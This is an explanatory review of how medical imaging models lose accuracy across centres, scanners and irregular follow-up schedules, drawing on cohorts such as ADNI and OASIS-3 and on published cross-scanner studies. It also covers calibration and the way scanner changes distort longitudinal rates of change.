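# Robustness of medical imaging models to multi-centre data and irregular follow-up

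## What differs between centres and between visits?

Deep-learning models for medical imaging learn from example scans to recognise a disease, forecast it or measure its progress. Most use a single scan. A longitudinal model uses several scans of the same person, as a radiologist does when comparing today's images with last year's. The training data come from longitudinal cohorts, groups of people who return for examinations over months or years. A large cohort usually spans many centres (hospitals, clinics or study sites), each with its own scanners, protocols and patients. A model is robust if it stays accurate at a centre, on a scanner or under a pattern of visits that its training data did not include.

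Mussa, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging*, found only 102 studies published from 2018 to 2025. About two thirds used MRI, and nearly half examined the brain, especially in Alzheimer's disease. Around half of the studies compared their longitudinal model with a single-scan version, and the longitudinal model performed better every time. This probably overstates the benefit, because models that perform worse than their own baseline are seldom published. The studies were also inconsistent in reporting the size of the improvement. Only 24% of the studies carried out external validation, which tests a model on data from centres or cohorts not used to build it.

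### One patient, four scans

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman joins a study of ageing and has four brain MRI scans in just over five years. Her records follow the format of OASIS-3, a public dataset from Washington University in St. Louis (OASIS, 2022). They give the number of days since she entered the study instead of calendar dates. A small file accompanying each image lists the scanner model and settings such as the echo time and repetition time, which control the contrast between tissues.

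| Day | Gap since last scan (Δt) | Scanner | Left hippocampus | Clinical rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Siemens Trio | 3,610 mm³ | 0 |
| 410 | 410 days | Siemens Trio | 3,560 mm³ | 0 |
| 1,530 | 1,120 days | Siemens Biograph mMR | 3,290 mm³ | 0.5 |
| 1,900 | 370 days | Siemens Biograph mMR | 3,250 mm³ | 0.5 |

The hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. The last column gives the outcome that a model has to learn here, the Clinical Dementia Rating, which runs from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe dementia). Some models take images as input, while others take volumes like those in the table, which a program such as FreeSurfer extracts from the images.

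Between day 410 and day 1,530, her hippocampus loses 270 mm³, compared with 50 mm³ in the interval before and 40 mm³ in the interval after. This is partly because the middle interval lasts three years, but the loss per year also doubles, from about 45 mm³ to 88 mm³, and then falls back to 40 mm³. These four rows are not enough to tell why. Her disease may have sped up for a while, which would fit the change in her rating, or the new machine may yield smaller volumes than the old one.

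OASIS tested this pair of machines by scanning 69 people on both within two weeks, too short a time for the hippocampus to shrink noticeably. Concordance between the machines, where 1 means identical measurements, was 0.83 for the left hippocampus and 0.79 for the right. Agreement on the ranking of people was better, at 0.92 and 0.91, which OASIS considers as good as repeat scans on one machine. The machines are therefore close to interchangeable for comparing one person with another, but detecting a loss of about 1% a year in one person is much harder. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), the North American study behind much of this literature, advises users in its *MRI Scanner Protocols* to assume that a participant's scans from before and after a change of scanner are not compatible.

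### What the models do with a series of scans

Classification is the most common task, at about 56% of the studies in the review by Mussa and colleagues. For example, a model may use a woman's scans so far to determine whether she has Alzheimer's disease now. Other models predict an event, such as dementia within three years or breast cancer within five. The time from the last scan to the forecast date is the prediction horizon. A model can also measure change itself. ADNI's *Tabular MR data* documents one such measure, the boundary shift integral. Software aligns a follow-up scan with an earlier scan of the same person and computes how much volume has changed at the edges of the brain. The calculation requires two scans, so a participant with only one has no boundary shift value.

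Most designs fall into a few families. Pooling, or feature aggregation (23% of studies), turns each scan into a list of numbers, then averages the lists or keeps the largest values. Pairwise designs pass two scans through identical copies of one network and learn from the difference. Sequence models (40%) use one network to turn each scan into numbers and another, usually a recurrent network, to process those numbers in order of visit and update a running summary. Generative models, which are less common, produce an image of what the next scan might look like.

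Averaging gives the same result whatever the order of the invented patient's four scans. A plain recurrent network responds to their order, but unless it also receives the dates, it treats a gap of 370 days and a gap of 1,120 days as one step each.

### The cohorts

In *Overview of ADNI MRI*, Jack, Arani and colleagues (2024) describe how ADNI's scanning methods have changed since scanning began in 2004. In the first phase, every centre scanned at a magnet strength of 1.5 tesla, and about a quarter of participants also had a scan at 3 tesla. From 2009, new participants were scanned at 3 tesla while existing ones stayed on their old 1.5-tesla machines. Since 2016, all participants have been scanned at 3 tesla. Sixty centres now take part, with scanners from GE, Philips and Siemens. A central laboratory at the Mayo Clinic sends the settings to each scanner electronically, certifies it, and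 recertifies it after a major upgrade.

Jack and colleagues warn that differences between machines remain and that users should adjust for them, but ADNI follows a much stricter protocol than other studies, according to *A machine learning approach for identifying anatomical biomarkers*. A model trained on ADNI therefore learns from dozens of centres that all follow the same protocol, which prepares it poorly for ordinary hospitals. ADNI participants typically return every six to twelve months, according to *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework*. Visits are less frequent in the current phase, in which volunteers are asked to come yearly for up to three years or every other year for up to five, according to Knight ADRC's *What is the ADNI-4?*.

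*Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes three dementia cohorts that are often used to test models built on ADNI. One is AIBL, the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study, which shares much of ADNI's technical set-up, uses both 1.5- and 3-tesla scanners, and plans a visit every 18 months. Another, MACC, comes from memory clinics in Singapore and uses only 3-tesla scanners. Its participants come about once a year and have an MRI at roughly half of their visits.

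OASIS-3 pools data from 1,378 people across three decades of projects at a single centre, but OASIS lists eight different Siemens scanners, so a patient can change scanner without changing centre. The gaps between scans are also long. *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset* (Hoagey, McKay and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.31 years between 3-tesla scans, with a standard deviation of 1.71 years, in the wider St. Louis collection from which OASIS-3 comes.

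Outside the brain, much of the data comes from cancer screening, where the timetable is more regular. The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers at 33 American centres from 2002 to 2004 and offered half of them three annual low-dose chest CT scans. Mammography intervals differ between countries. Britain invites women every three years between the ages of 50 and 71, and Sweden every 18 to 24 months from 40 to 74. In the United States, which has no national programme that sends invitations, intervals of one or two years are common.

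### Shifts between centres

A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these shifts by which part of the chain from patient to label has changed. In its notation, X is the image, Y is the label or outcome, and Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z.

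In an acquisition shift, P(X|Z) changes, so the same anatomy produces a different image. Castro and colleagues give the example of a tumour-outlining model trained on 3-tesla research scans and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners. The scanner effect is the part of an image or measurement that comes from the machine or its settings rather than the patient. Researchers can simulate this shift within one dataset by varying each scanner's share of the test images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) does this with PadChest, which contains chest X-rays from two scanners, and EMBED, which contains mammograms from six. However, a hospital may send its sicker patients to one scanner, in which case varying the shares also changes the mix of patients.

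A population shift changes P(Z), the mix of anatomies. At their first visit, OASIS-3 participants are on average four years younger than ADNI's, and younger brains have lost less tissue. Castro and colleagues argue that a good model should in principle still work after such a shift, provided that its training data covered the kinds of patient it is later used on. ADNI's first three phases excluded people with cortical infarcts, areas of the brain's outer layer that have died for lack of blood, while the MACC cohort includes patients with vascular dementia. A model trained on those phases has had few examples of such damage to learn from.

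Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the proportion of people with the disease. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, 18% of ADNI participants had dementia at the first visit, compared with 9% in AIBL and 38% in MACC. If developers know the new proportion, they can correct for the shift fairly simply by reweighting the training cases to match it.

No such correction exists for a change in labelling practice, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. P(Y|X) changes, so the same image would get a different label. For instance, radiologists grade breast density on mammograms in four classes, and one centre may habitually put borderline breasts a class higher than another. Somebody then has to align the labels or redo them.

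Castro and colleagues add manifestation shift, a change in P(Z|Y), where the label stays the same but the disease looks different in the body. The label "dementia" is an example, because ADNI recruits for Alzheimer's disease, whereas 134 of the 187 OASIS-3 participants with dementia at the start had another form. Moving from one centre to another usually brings several of these shifts at once, and a drop in accuracy alone does not show which of them caused it.

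### Shifts between visits

That scheme deals with one image at a time. Series of scans can also differ in timing, even when every image comes from the same machine.

The number of visits varies widely. Half of the people in OASIS-3 had a single MRI session and only 93 had four, while some ADNI participants have more than 20 recorded time points. Longitudinal models usually learn from much shorter histories, with two to four scans used in 78% of the studies that Mussa and colleagues reviewed.

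Follow-up intervals also vary, even when everyone keeps their appointments. *Correlation transfer function analysis as a biomarker for Alzheimer brain plasticity* reports that ADNI took functional MRI scans at baseline, 3, 6 and 12 months and yearly after that, so the planned gap grew from 3 months to 12. ADNI also assigns schedules by diagnosis at screening, according to its *Protocols, Phases, and Schedules*. In the registry entry for the current phase, which Syfrah reproduces, cognitive tests fall at months 24 and 48 for healthy participants, every 12 months for those with mild impairment, and at months 12 and 24 for those with dementia. A model given those dates could therefore predict a diagnosis from them alone.

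Scan dates need careful handling. ADNI warns users not to confuse the scan date in its MRI tables with the field of the same name in its clinical tables. Zhang and colleagues followed ADNI's convention of merging a scan and a clinical assessment into one time point if they were within six months of each other, and used the clinical date. This is sensible, but it can make the recorded interval between two scans wrong by several months, and in the worst case by nearly a year.

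The risk a model should predict depends on the prediction horizon. Suppose that 10% of people with mild impairment develop dementia each year. Then 10% have it after one year and 27% after three. A model trained to predict three-year risk will appear to greatly overestimate risk if a clinic reads its outputs as one-year risks, even though the patients and scanners have not changed.

Some follow-up scans are also missing. Castro and colleagues describe the standard statistical distinction between three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if, for example, a scanner breaks down. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as age. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the unseen value itself, as when a patient drops out because of a decline that the next scan would have shown. This kind of dropout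 makes a cohort look healthier over time than its members really are.

### AUC and calibration

Most studies in this field report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who later develop dementia, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who do not. The case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a case and a non-case, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With more than two diagnoses, such as normal, mildly impaired and demented, researchers often average the AUC over the classes and call the result mAUC.

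The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.83 if the model halved every score, even though the predicted probabilities would change. Calibration measures how well those probabilities match the observed rates of disease. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them develop the disease. If 40 do, the model understates the risk, even if it ranks patients well.

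Prevalence shift damages calibration in particular. If a model is calibrated in a cohort where 20% of people have the disease and then used in a clinic where 5% do, with everything else equal, a patient whose predicted risk is 50% has a true risk of about 17% by Bayes' rule. The AUC does not reveal this error because the ranking of patients is unchanged. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore recommends recalibrating after such a shift.

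It also cautions against accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most common measures in medical image analysis, because both depend on prevalence. The F1 score combines the share of cases that a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A model that finds 80% of cases and correctly rules out 90% of non-cases has an F1 score of 0.84 when half of the patients are ill, but 0.43 when 5% are ill.

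## How much accuracy does a model lose at a new centre?

A model usually becomes less accurate at a new centre, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to everything the model had learned. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 10–25% across 50 studies when models were applied to unseen populations. This is probably higher than the average for all models, because the review included only studies explicitly about population shifts. The figure also combines the effects of new patients and new scanners.

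### Why scanners produce different images

An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and measures the signal that comes back. The repetition time (TR) is the time between pulses, and the echo time (TE) is the delay between a pulse and the measurement. Each tissue recovers from a pulse at a speed described by a constant called T1, and its signal fades at a speed described by another constant, T2. In a spin echo, the simplest type of scan, a tissue's brightness is proportional to its water content multiplied by

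(1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

At 3 tesla, T1 is about 830 milliseconds in the brain's white matter and 1,330 in its grey matter, and T2 is about 80 and 110 milliseconds respectively. If we ignore water content, white matter looks 40% brighter than grey matter with a TR of 500 milliseconds and a TE of 10, but only 30% brighter with a TR of 700 and a TE of 20. Software that uses brightness to find the boundary between the two tissues could therefore draw it in different places when the same brain is scanned with each setting.

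In X-ray imaging, beam energy determines how strongly each tissue absorbs the X-rays, and the dose affects how grainy the image is. CT also uses X-rays, but it reports density on a standard scale fixed by water and air, so its values are easier to compare between machines. Its images still vary with slice thickness and with the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. The chest CT collection in *GreenRFM* (2026) includes scans with slices of 0.625 mm or 5 mm and a sharp or smooth kernel. A 4 mm nodule spans several of the thin slices but blurs into the surrounding lung in a thick one. Manufacturers also apply their own processing to images and rarely disclose the details.

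A network learns any feature that reduces its errors on the training images, whether the feature comes from the disease or the scanner. It may learn to recognise a tumour by a fine texture that another manufacturer's software smooths away. If one scanner in the training data imaged sicker patients than the others did, the network can also treat that scanner's characteristic marks as signs of disease.

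### Testing on another manufacturer's scanners

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues at Duke University, 2024) measured the loss of accuracy on seven public datasets. The team divided each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer. Within each group, they used two thirds of the patients for training, a sixth for validation and a sixth for testing. They trained one model per group and tested it on the test patients from both groups. They put all images on a common brightness scale but did nothing else to help the models adapt, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times with different random seeds.

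The table shows the mean AUC over the ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Task | Trained on | Same manufacturer | Other manufacturer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, kidney tumour | Not Siemens | 0.819 ± 0.059 | 0.763 ± 0.062 | −0.056 |
| CT, malignant lung nodule | GE | 0.932 ± 0.038 | 0.900 ± 0.071 | −0.032 |
| CT, malignant lung nodule | Not GE | 0.943 ± 0.022 | 0.895 ± 0.060 | −0.048 |
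| CT, head and neck tumour | GE | 0.942 ± 0.010 | 0.924 ± 0.056 | −0.018 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | Not GE | 0.943 ± 0.009 | 0.928 ± 0.056 | −0.015 |
| CT, virus status of throat cancer | GE | 0.749 ± 0.052 | 0.751 ± 0.053 | +0.002 |
| CT, virus status of throat cancer | Toshiba | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.738 ± 0.121 | +0.013 |
| MRI, prostate tumour | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.033 | 0.505 ± 0.074 | −0.286 |
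| MRI, prostate tumour | Not Siemens | 0.692 ± 0.061 | 0.657 ± 0.089 | −0.035 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | GE | 0.836 ± 0.085 | 0.764 ± 0.138 | −0.072 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.138 | 0.796 ± 0.086 | +0.005 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | Manufacturer "3" | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.880 ± 0.030 | −0.018 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | Manufacturer "5" | 0.917 ± 0.071 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | −0.116 |

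Ten of the thirteen models did worse on the other manufacturer's images. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller loss for CT to its being more standardised. The MRI average depends heavily on the prostate model trained on Siemens images, which fell to 0.505, no better than guessing. Without that model, the MRI average would be −0.034, about half the loss for X-ray. The X-ray average comes from only two models at one Brazilian hospital. The evidence that CT models lose little is stronger, and a newer result agrees with it. In *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification*, a model that outlines pneumonia on CT had a median overlap with the reference outlines of 0.83 on GE and Siemens scanners and 0.85 on Philips scanners, although each group was small.

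Both prostate models did much worse on unfamiliar scanners than the model trained on that kind of scanner. On the Siemens images, the non-Siemens model scored 0.134 lower than the Siemens model. On the non-Siemens images, the Siemens model scored 0.187 lower than the non-Siemens model. These comparisons are fairer than each model's drop in score between its own scanners and the unfamiliar ones, because they test both models on the same patients. That drop was 0.286 for the Siemens model and 0.035 for the non-Siemens model, partly because each figure compares two sets of patients, and one set may be harder. The non-Siemens images were hard even for the model trained on such images, which scored only 0.692.

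It is also unclear whether the scanner alone caused the prostate losses. Those scans came from three Dutch hospitals, so differences between manufacturers may partly reflect differences between the hospitals and their patients. Losses were smaller for the breast scans, which all came from Duke.

Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The breast model trained on GE images lost 0.072, but its scores on Siemens images had a standard deviation of 0.138, as did those of the model trained on Siemens images. Both models' scores varied much less on GE test patients, so the large spread is probably due to the small number of Siemens test patients. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty, but less than averaging ten separate studies would, because every run draws on the same pool of patients. Only the largest losses, such as those of the Siemens prostate model and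 the X-ray model trained on manufacturer "5", are clearly distinguishable from noise.

Guo and colleagues then tried two simple remedies on the prostate, lung nodule and kidney datasets, with three runs each. One was to replace 10% to 50% of the training images with images from the target scanner, duplicating some when there were too few. This made little difference for CT, where the models had lost little accuracy, but it noticeably helped one of the prostate models. It is unclear which one, because they describe the Siemens model as the one that transfers well, but in their main results it fails completely.

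The other remedy was to add random noise to the training images so that the network would rely less on fine texture. It never improved accuracy on the other manufacturer's scans, and it also reduced accuracy on the original scanner. But if the team added the noise after rescaling the images, even the weakest noise was as strong as the variation within the image, and a lower level might have done less harm.

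### Two mammography systems in one screening programme

The Duke models were research models built for the experiment. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested four finished models: Mirai, iCAD ProFound AI Risk, Transpara Risk and a Google model. Each estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that radiologists have judged clear. The study used 112,621 such mammograms, taken between 2014 and 2017 at two sites of the British screening programme. Over five years of follow-up, 1,225 of the women developed cancer. Under an agreement with the companies, the paper reports the models' results under the aliases DL-1 to DL-4.

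| Algorithm | All | Philips | GE | Interval cancers | Later cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| DL-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| DL-3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Only DL-3 differed significantly between the two systems. This is encouraging, but the other three may still have lost accuracy in Britain, because the study compares two new settings with each other and includes no test on the developers' own data. Mirai, for example, was trained on Hologic mammograms from Boston, with a method meant to make its predictions independent of the device, so both British systems were new to it. An algorithm that lost the same amount of accuracy on Philips and GE images would appear stable in this comparison.

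DL-3's weakness on Philips images may come from the scanner, the women or both. The Philips images all came from Cambridge and Huntingdon and the GE images all from Norfolk and Norwich, so the scanner and the site changed together. The two sites serve the same region under the same national programme, which limits the differences between the two groups of women but does not remove them.

For the other three algorithms, the time until diagnosis affected accuracy more than the system did. Interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening visit, appeared a median of 586 days after the mammogram. The later cancers were found at the next screening, at about three years, or in the interval after it, at a median of more than four years. The AUC of DL-1, DL-2 and DL-4 was 0.06 to 0.08 lower for later cancers than for interval cancers, but differed by at most 0.02 between the systems.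 Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the algorithms partly pick up small signs of existing cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

Accuracy is also lower for later cancers on a third make of machine, Hologic. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish mammograms taken only on Hologic systems. Mirai's AUC fell from 0.76 for interval cancers to 0.71 for cancers found after at least one more screening round, and Transpara Risk's fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Researchers who test a model at a new centre with a longer prediction horizon could therefore mistake this decline for a failure to transfer.

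The algorithms also failed to process some images. On the first attempt, DL-1, the most accurate algorithm, returned no score for 1,121 of 113,663 mammograms (0.99%), compared with 337 (0.30%) for DL-4, 16 for DL-2 and two for DL-3. The team obtained scores for some of these mammograms by editing or deleting entries in the image files' headers. They had already excluded 17,082 examinations with non-standard views because none of the algorithms can handle those views. The AUC covers only mammograms scored by all four algorithms, so it doesn't reflect these failures.

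Rothwell and colleagues also measured the percentage of future cancers that fell within the highest 4% of each algorithm's scores, matching the share of women the British programme considers acceptable to recall. The figure was 19.7% for DL-1 and 10.4% for DL-3. A cut-off based on rank adjusts automatically if a new scanner raises everyone's score. A fixed cut-off at a clinic would not adjust, and the study did not test one.

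### Hospital identity as a shortcut

Researchers have known since 2018 that a network can recognise the hospital an image came from and use that hospital's disease rate in its prediction. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

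The team trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The network responded strongly to a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but it did not need the marker. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

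Knowing which hospital an image came from greatly helps a model score well on pooled data. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.86, the average of these two shares.

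The team's pneumonia model, which was trained on data from both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than its AUC within Mount Sinai (0.805) or the NIH (0.733). Its AUC on the combined test set was higher, at 0.931, because that figure partly reflected its ability to tell the two hospitals apart. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates the loss at a new centre. Models trained at a single hospital cannot gain in this way, and they lost less. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither had a statistically significant loss in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases of pneumonia.

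Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept pneumonia at 5% overall, but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test set and 0.641 in Indiana. The hospitals and their scanners were the same in both versions, so the difference in disease rates made the model look better on data from the training hospitals and perform worse elsewhere.

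The shortcut can also arise within a single hospital. The team could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency X-rays apart without error, and later found that the two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). A model that a hospital trains only for its own use could therefore still learn to predict pneumonia from the type of machine that took the X-ray.

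The problem persists in recent work. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests models that grade liver scarring on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. It compares the usual method, in which every scanner contributes to both training and test data, with one that keeps a whole scanner for testing. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage, made up 38%, 61% and 52% of the examinations on the three scanners. The score was how often a model correctly ranked two patients from the same scanner, so a model could not improve its score by recognising the scanner. A deep network fell from 0.750 to 0.646 when its test scanner was missing from training. A random forest (a simpler model that combines many decision trees), which used measurements of shape and texture, fell from 0.723 to 0.561. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant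 under the usual method.

The audit also uncovered a software error that the usual method had hidden. In 115 examinations, the program had located the liver incorrectly and set most of the forest's measurements to zero. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients happened to have cirrhosis, so the forest learned to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.171, far worse than guessing, when it was trained only on data from the first two, and 0.726 when it was trained on data from all three.

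Fixed cut-offs also transferred poorly. On the scanner where 61% of patients had cirrhosis, the deep network's standard cut-off of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 39.1%, the same as labelling every patient free of cirrhosis. Choosing the cut-off using that scanner's own labels raised accuracy to 73.9%. All of these figures come from one dataset, and the third scanner had already been used to guide the models' development, so its results are not a completely independent test.

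### Pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images. They often leave it unchanged, or "frozen", and train a simple classifier on its output. One might hope that training on so many images would make the network's output independent of the scanner.

In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify the centre a brain MRI came from, using two collections of autism research data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.948 using a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.956 using an identical network with random weights, and 0.95 using the image itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. Pretraining therefore neither created nor removed the information that identifies the centre.

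*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) compared eight ways of turning a scan into numbers, including four foundation models, on 17 public brain MRI datasets. The task was to recognise the type of MRI scan, such as T1- or T2-weighted, which is easy for a human expert. Classifiers trained on examples from the same dataset had an average accuracy of 84–97%, with each scan type weighted equally. On a dataset absent from training, this fell to 44–72%. The model with the best result on new datasets, 3DINO, also made it easiest to tell which dataset a scan came from, so a model that retains this information does not necessarily fail at a new centre.

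Luu and Tuchinov found a better explanation in how the models represent the difference between scan types. A model represents each scan as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In one dataset, the T2 scans may lie to the right of the T1 scans, and in another they may lie above them. A classifier trained to tell them apart by their left-right position then fails on the second dataset, even though its scans are just as clearly separated. Classifiers transferred better between datasets when the direction from T1 to T2 scans was more similar.

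3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which learned from CT and MRI scans of many organs, were best at recognising scan type. Two models pretrained on brain MRI were not significantly better than an untrained network. The advantage of broad pretraining largely disappeared for recognising the person's sex, where no model exceeded 69% on new datasets and guessing would give 50%. Most diseases are probably closer to sex than to scan type in how subtle their signs are, because scan type affects the whole image.

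In mammography, specialised pretraining has worked somewhat better. Nguyen and Mehta (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, trained classifiers on three datasets using 15 frozen models and tested them on 12 other datasets. Mammo-FM and MaMA, which had learned from mammograms together with text, had the best average results. But DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, was competitive, and even the leading models did poorly on some datasets. *Mammo-FM* (2025) reports that pretraining on data from several institutions, rather than one, raised the model's AUC for cancer by 13–15% on two outside datasets. Some or all of this gain may have come simply from the larger number of images.

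Developers' own tests can also be too reassuring. Five partner organisations tried *nnFoundation* (2026), a family of 3D models for radiology, on their own tasks without the developers' involvement. The results varied more than in the internal benchmark. The partners also used their own software and training methods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Separating the scanner from the patients

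Most of these studies cannot separate the loss of accuracy due to the scanner from the loss due to the patients. The same applies to tests of dementia models across cohorts, where the scanners, patients and visit schedules all change together. Holding out all the data from one scanner, as Pritha and colleagues did, gives a realistic estimate of the total loss but does not show how much each factor contributes.

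One approach is to adjust statistically for differences between patients. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and autism diagnosis from the networks' output, the score for identifying the centre kept at least 95% of its value. Those three characteristics are therefore unlikely to explain the centre's signature, but the method can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, which might include patients at one centre moving their heads more during the scan.

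Scanning the same people on several machines removes the problem, because any systematic difference must then come from the equipment or how staff use it. The *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026) describe ON-Harmony, in which 20 people were scanned on up to eight 3-tesla machines from three manufacturers. Some had repeat scans on the same machine, which show how much measurements vary without a change of scanner. *CATNUS* (2025) tested software that outlines parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, on 80 scans of one healthy man from a dataset collected on many scanners. Scans of a single person show the scanner effect very clearly, but not whether it is the same in older or diseased brains.

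Such data can also show why a model is unstable. Luu and Tuchinov describe an experiment in which Navarro-González and colleagues compared networks on scans of the same 20 people from eight scanners. Networks trained to predict anatomy or age gave stable results across scanners, while those trained without labels did not. Rahbar reports that Yamashita and colleagues used repeat scans of the same people to estimate how much the equipment and the choice of participants each contributed to differences between centres. Both effects were about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders under study, so correcting for the scanner alone would leave much of the difference in place.

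Pathologists can isolate the scanner's effect, because a tissue sample does not change between scans. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used slides from 112 tumours, all stained at one hospital and scanned on three machines. The researchers trained classifiers on each machine's images and tested them on images from one of the three. Several foundation models were noticeably less accurate when the training and test machines differed, while two, TITAN and UNI-v2, lost little accuracy. The patients and the staining were the same throughout, so the machine must have caused the drop.

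Scanning the same subject on different scanners is harder with living patients. The volunteers in travelling studies are usually healthy, so their scans can show that a model's output changes with the scanner, but not how many more cancers or cases of dementia it would miss. Measuring that requires people with the disease to have a second scan soon after the first. For mammography and CT, this means extra radiation, although reconstructing one CT scan in several ways can at least test the effects of slice thickness and reconstruction kernel without further exposure.

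## What if the scanner changes during a patient's follow-up?

Comparing a patient's new scan with an old one from the same scanner removes much of the scanner effect, because the scanner affects both scans in a similar way. If the scanner changes between the two scans, for example because the hospital upgrades it or the patient transfers to another centre, the difference between the scanners looks like a change in the patient.

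### How an offset becomes a yearly rate

If the same scanner is used at both visits, a constant bias largely cancels when the volumes are compared. Suppose the scanner adds a fixed offset b to every volume. A structure with true volumes V₁ and V₂ is then measured as V₁ + b and V₂ + b, and the difference is still the true change, V₂ − V₁. If the scanner shifts volumes by a fixed percentage instead, the percentage change is still correct and the absolute change has only a small error. For example, a scanner that reads 3% low measures a true loss of 50 mm³ as 48.5 mm³. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because a scanner's behaviour can drift and patients do not always lie in the same position.

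Now suppose the first scan comes from a machine with offset b₁ and the second from one with offset b₂. The measured change is (V₂ − V₁) + δ, where δ = b₂ − b₁. Dividing by the follow-up interval Δt, in years, gives

measured yearly rate = true yearly rate + δ/Δt

The size of δ depends on the two scanners, not the time between scans, so the error in the rate is largest when the scans are close together. The table shows the result for a person whose brain shrinks by 0.5% a year.

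| Interval | Same scanner | New scanner adds 1% apparent loss | New scanner hides 1% of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% loss a year | 2.5% loss a year | 1.5% growth a year |
| 1 year | 0.5% loss a year | 1.5% loss a year | 0.5% growth a year |
| 4 years | 0.5% loss a year | 0.75% loss a year | 0.25% loss a year |

The effects of centre and interval therefore interact. If a clinic treats a loss of more than 1% a year as a warning sign, a change of scanner that adds 1% to the measured loss will trigger a false alarm for this person after six months or a year, but not after four years. Two hospitals that make the same upgrade could have very different numbers of false alarms because one calls patients back sooner.

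Extra scans do not necessarily help. Suppose this person has four yearly scans and the scanner that adds 1% arrives after the second. A straight line through all four scans gives a loss of 0.9% a year, slightly worse than the 0.83% from the first and last scans alone. Random measurement noise tends to average out as scans accumulate, but the offset is present in every scan from the new machine. An analyst who knows when the scanner changed can allow for a step at that point and estimate the slope from changes between scans on the same machine. This cannot be done for a patient with only one scan on each machine.

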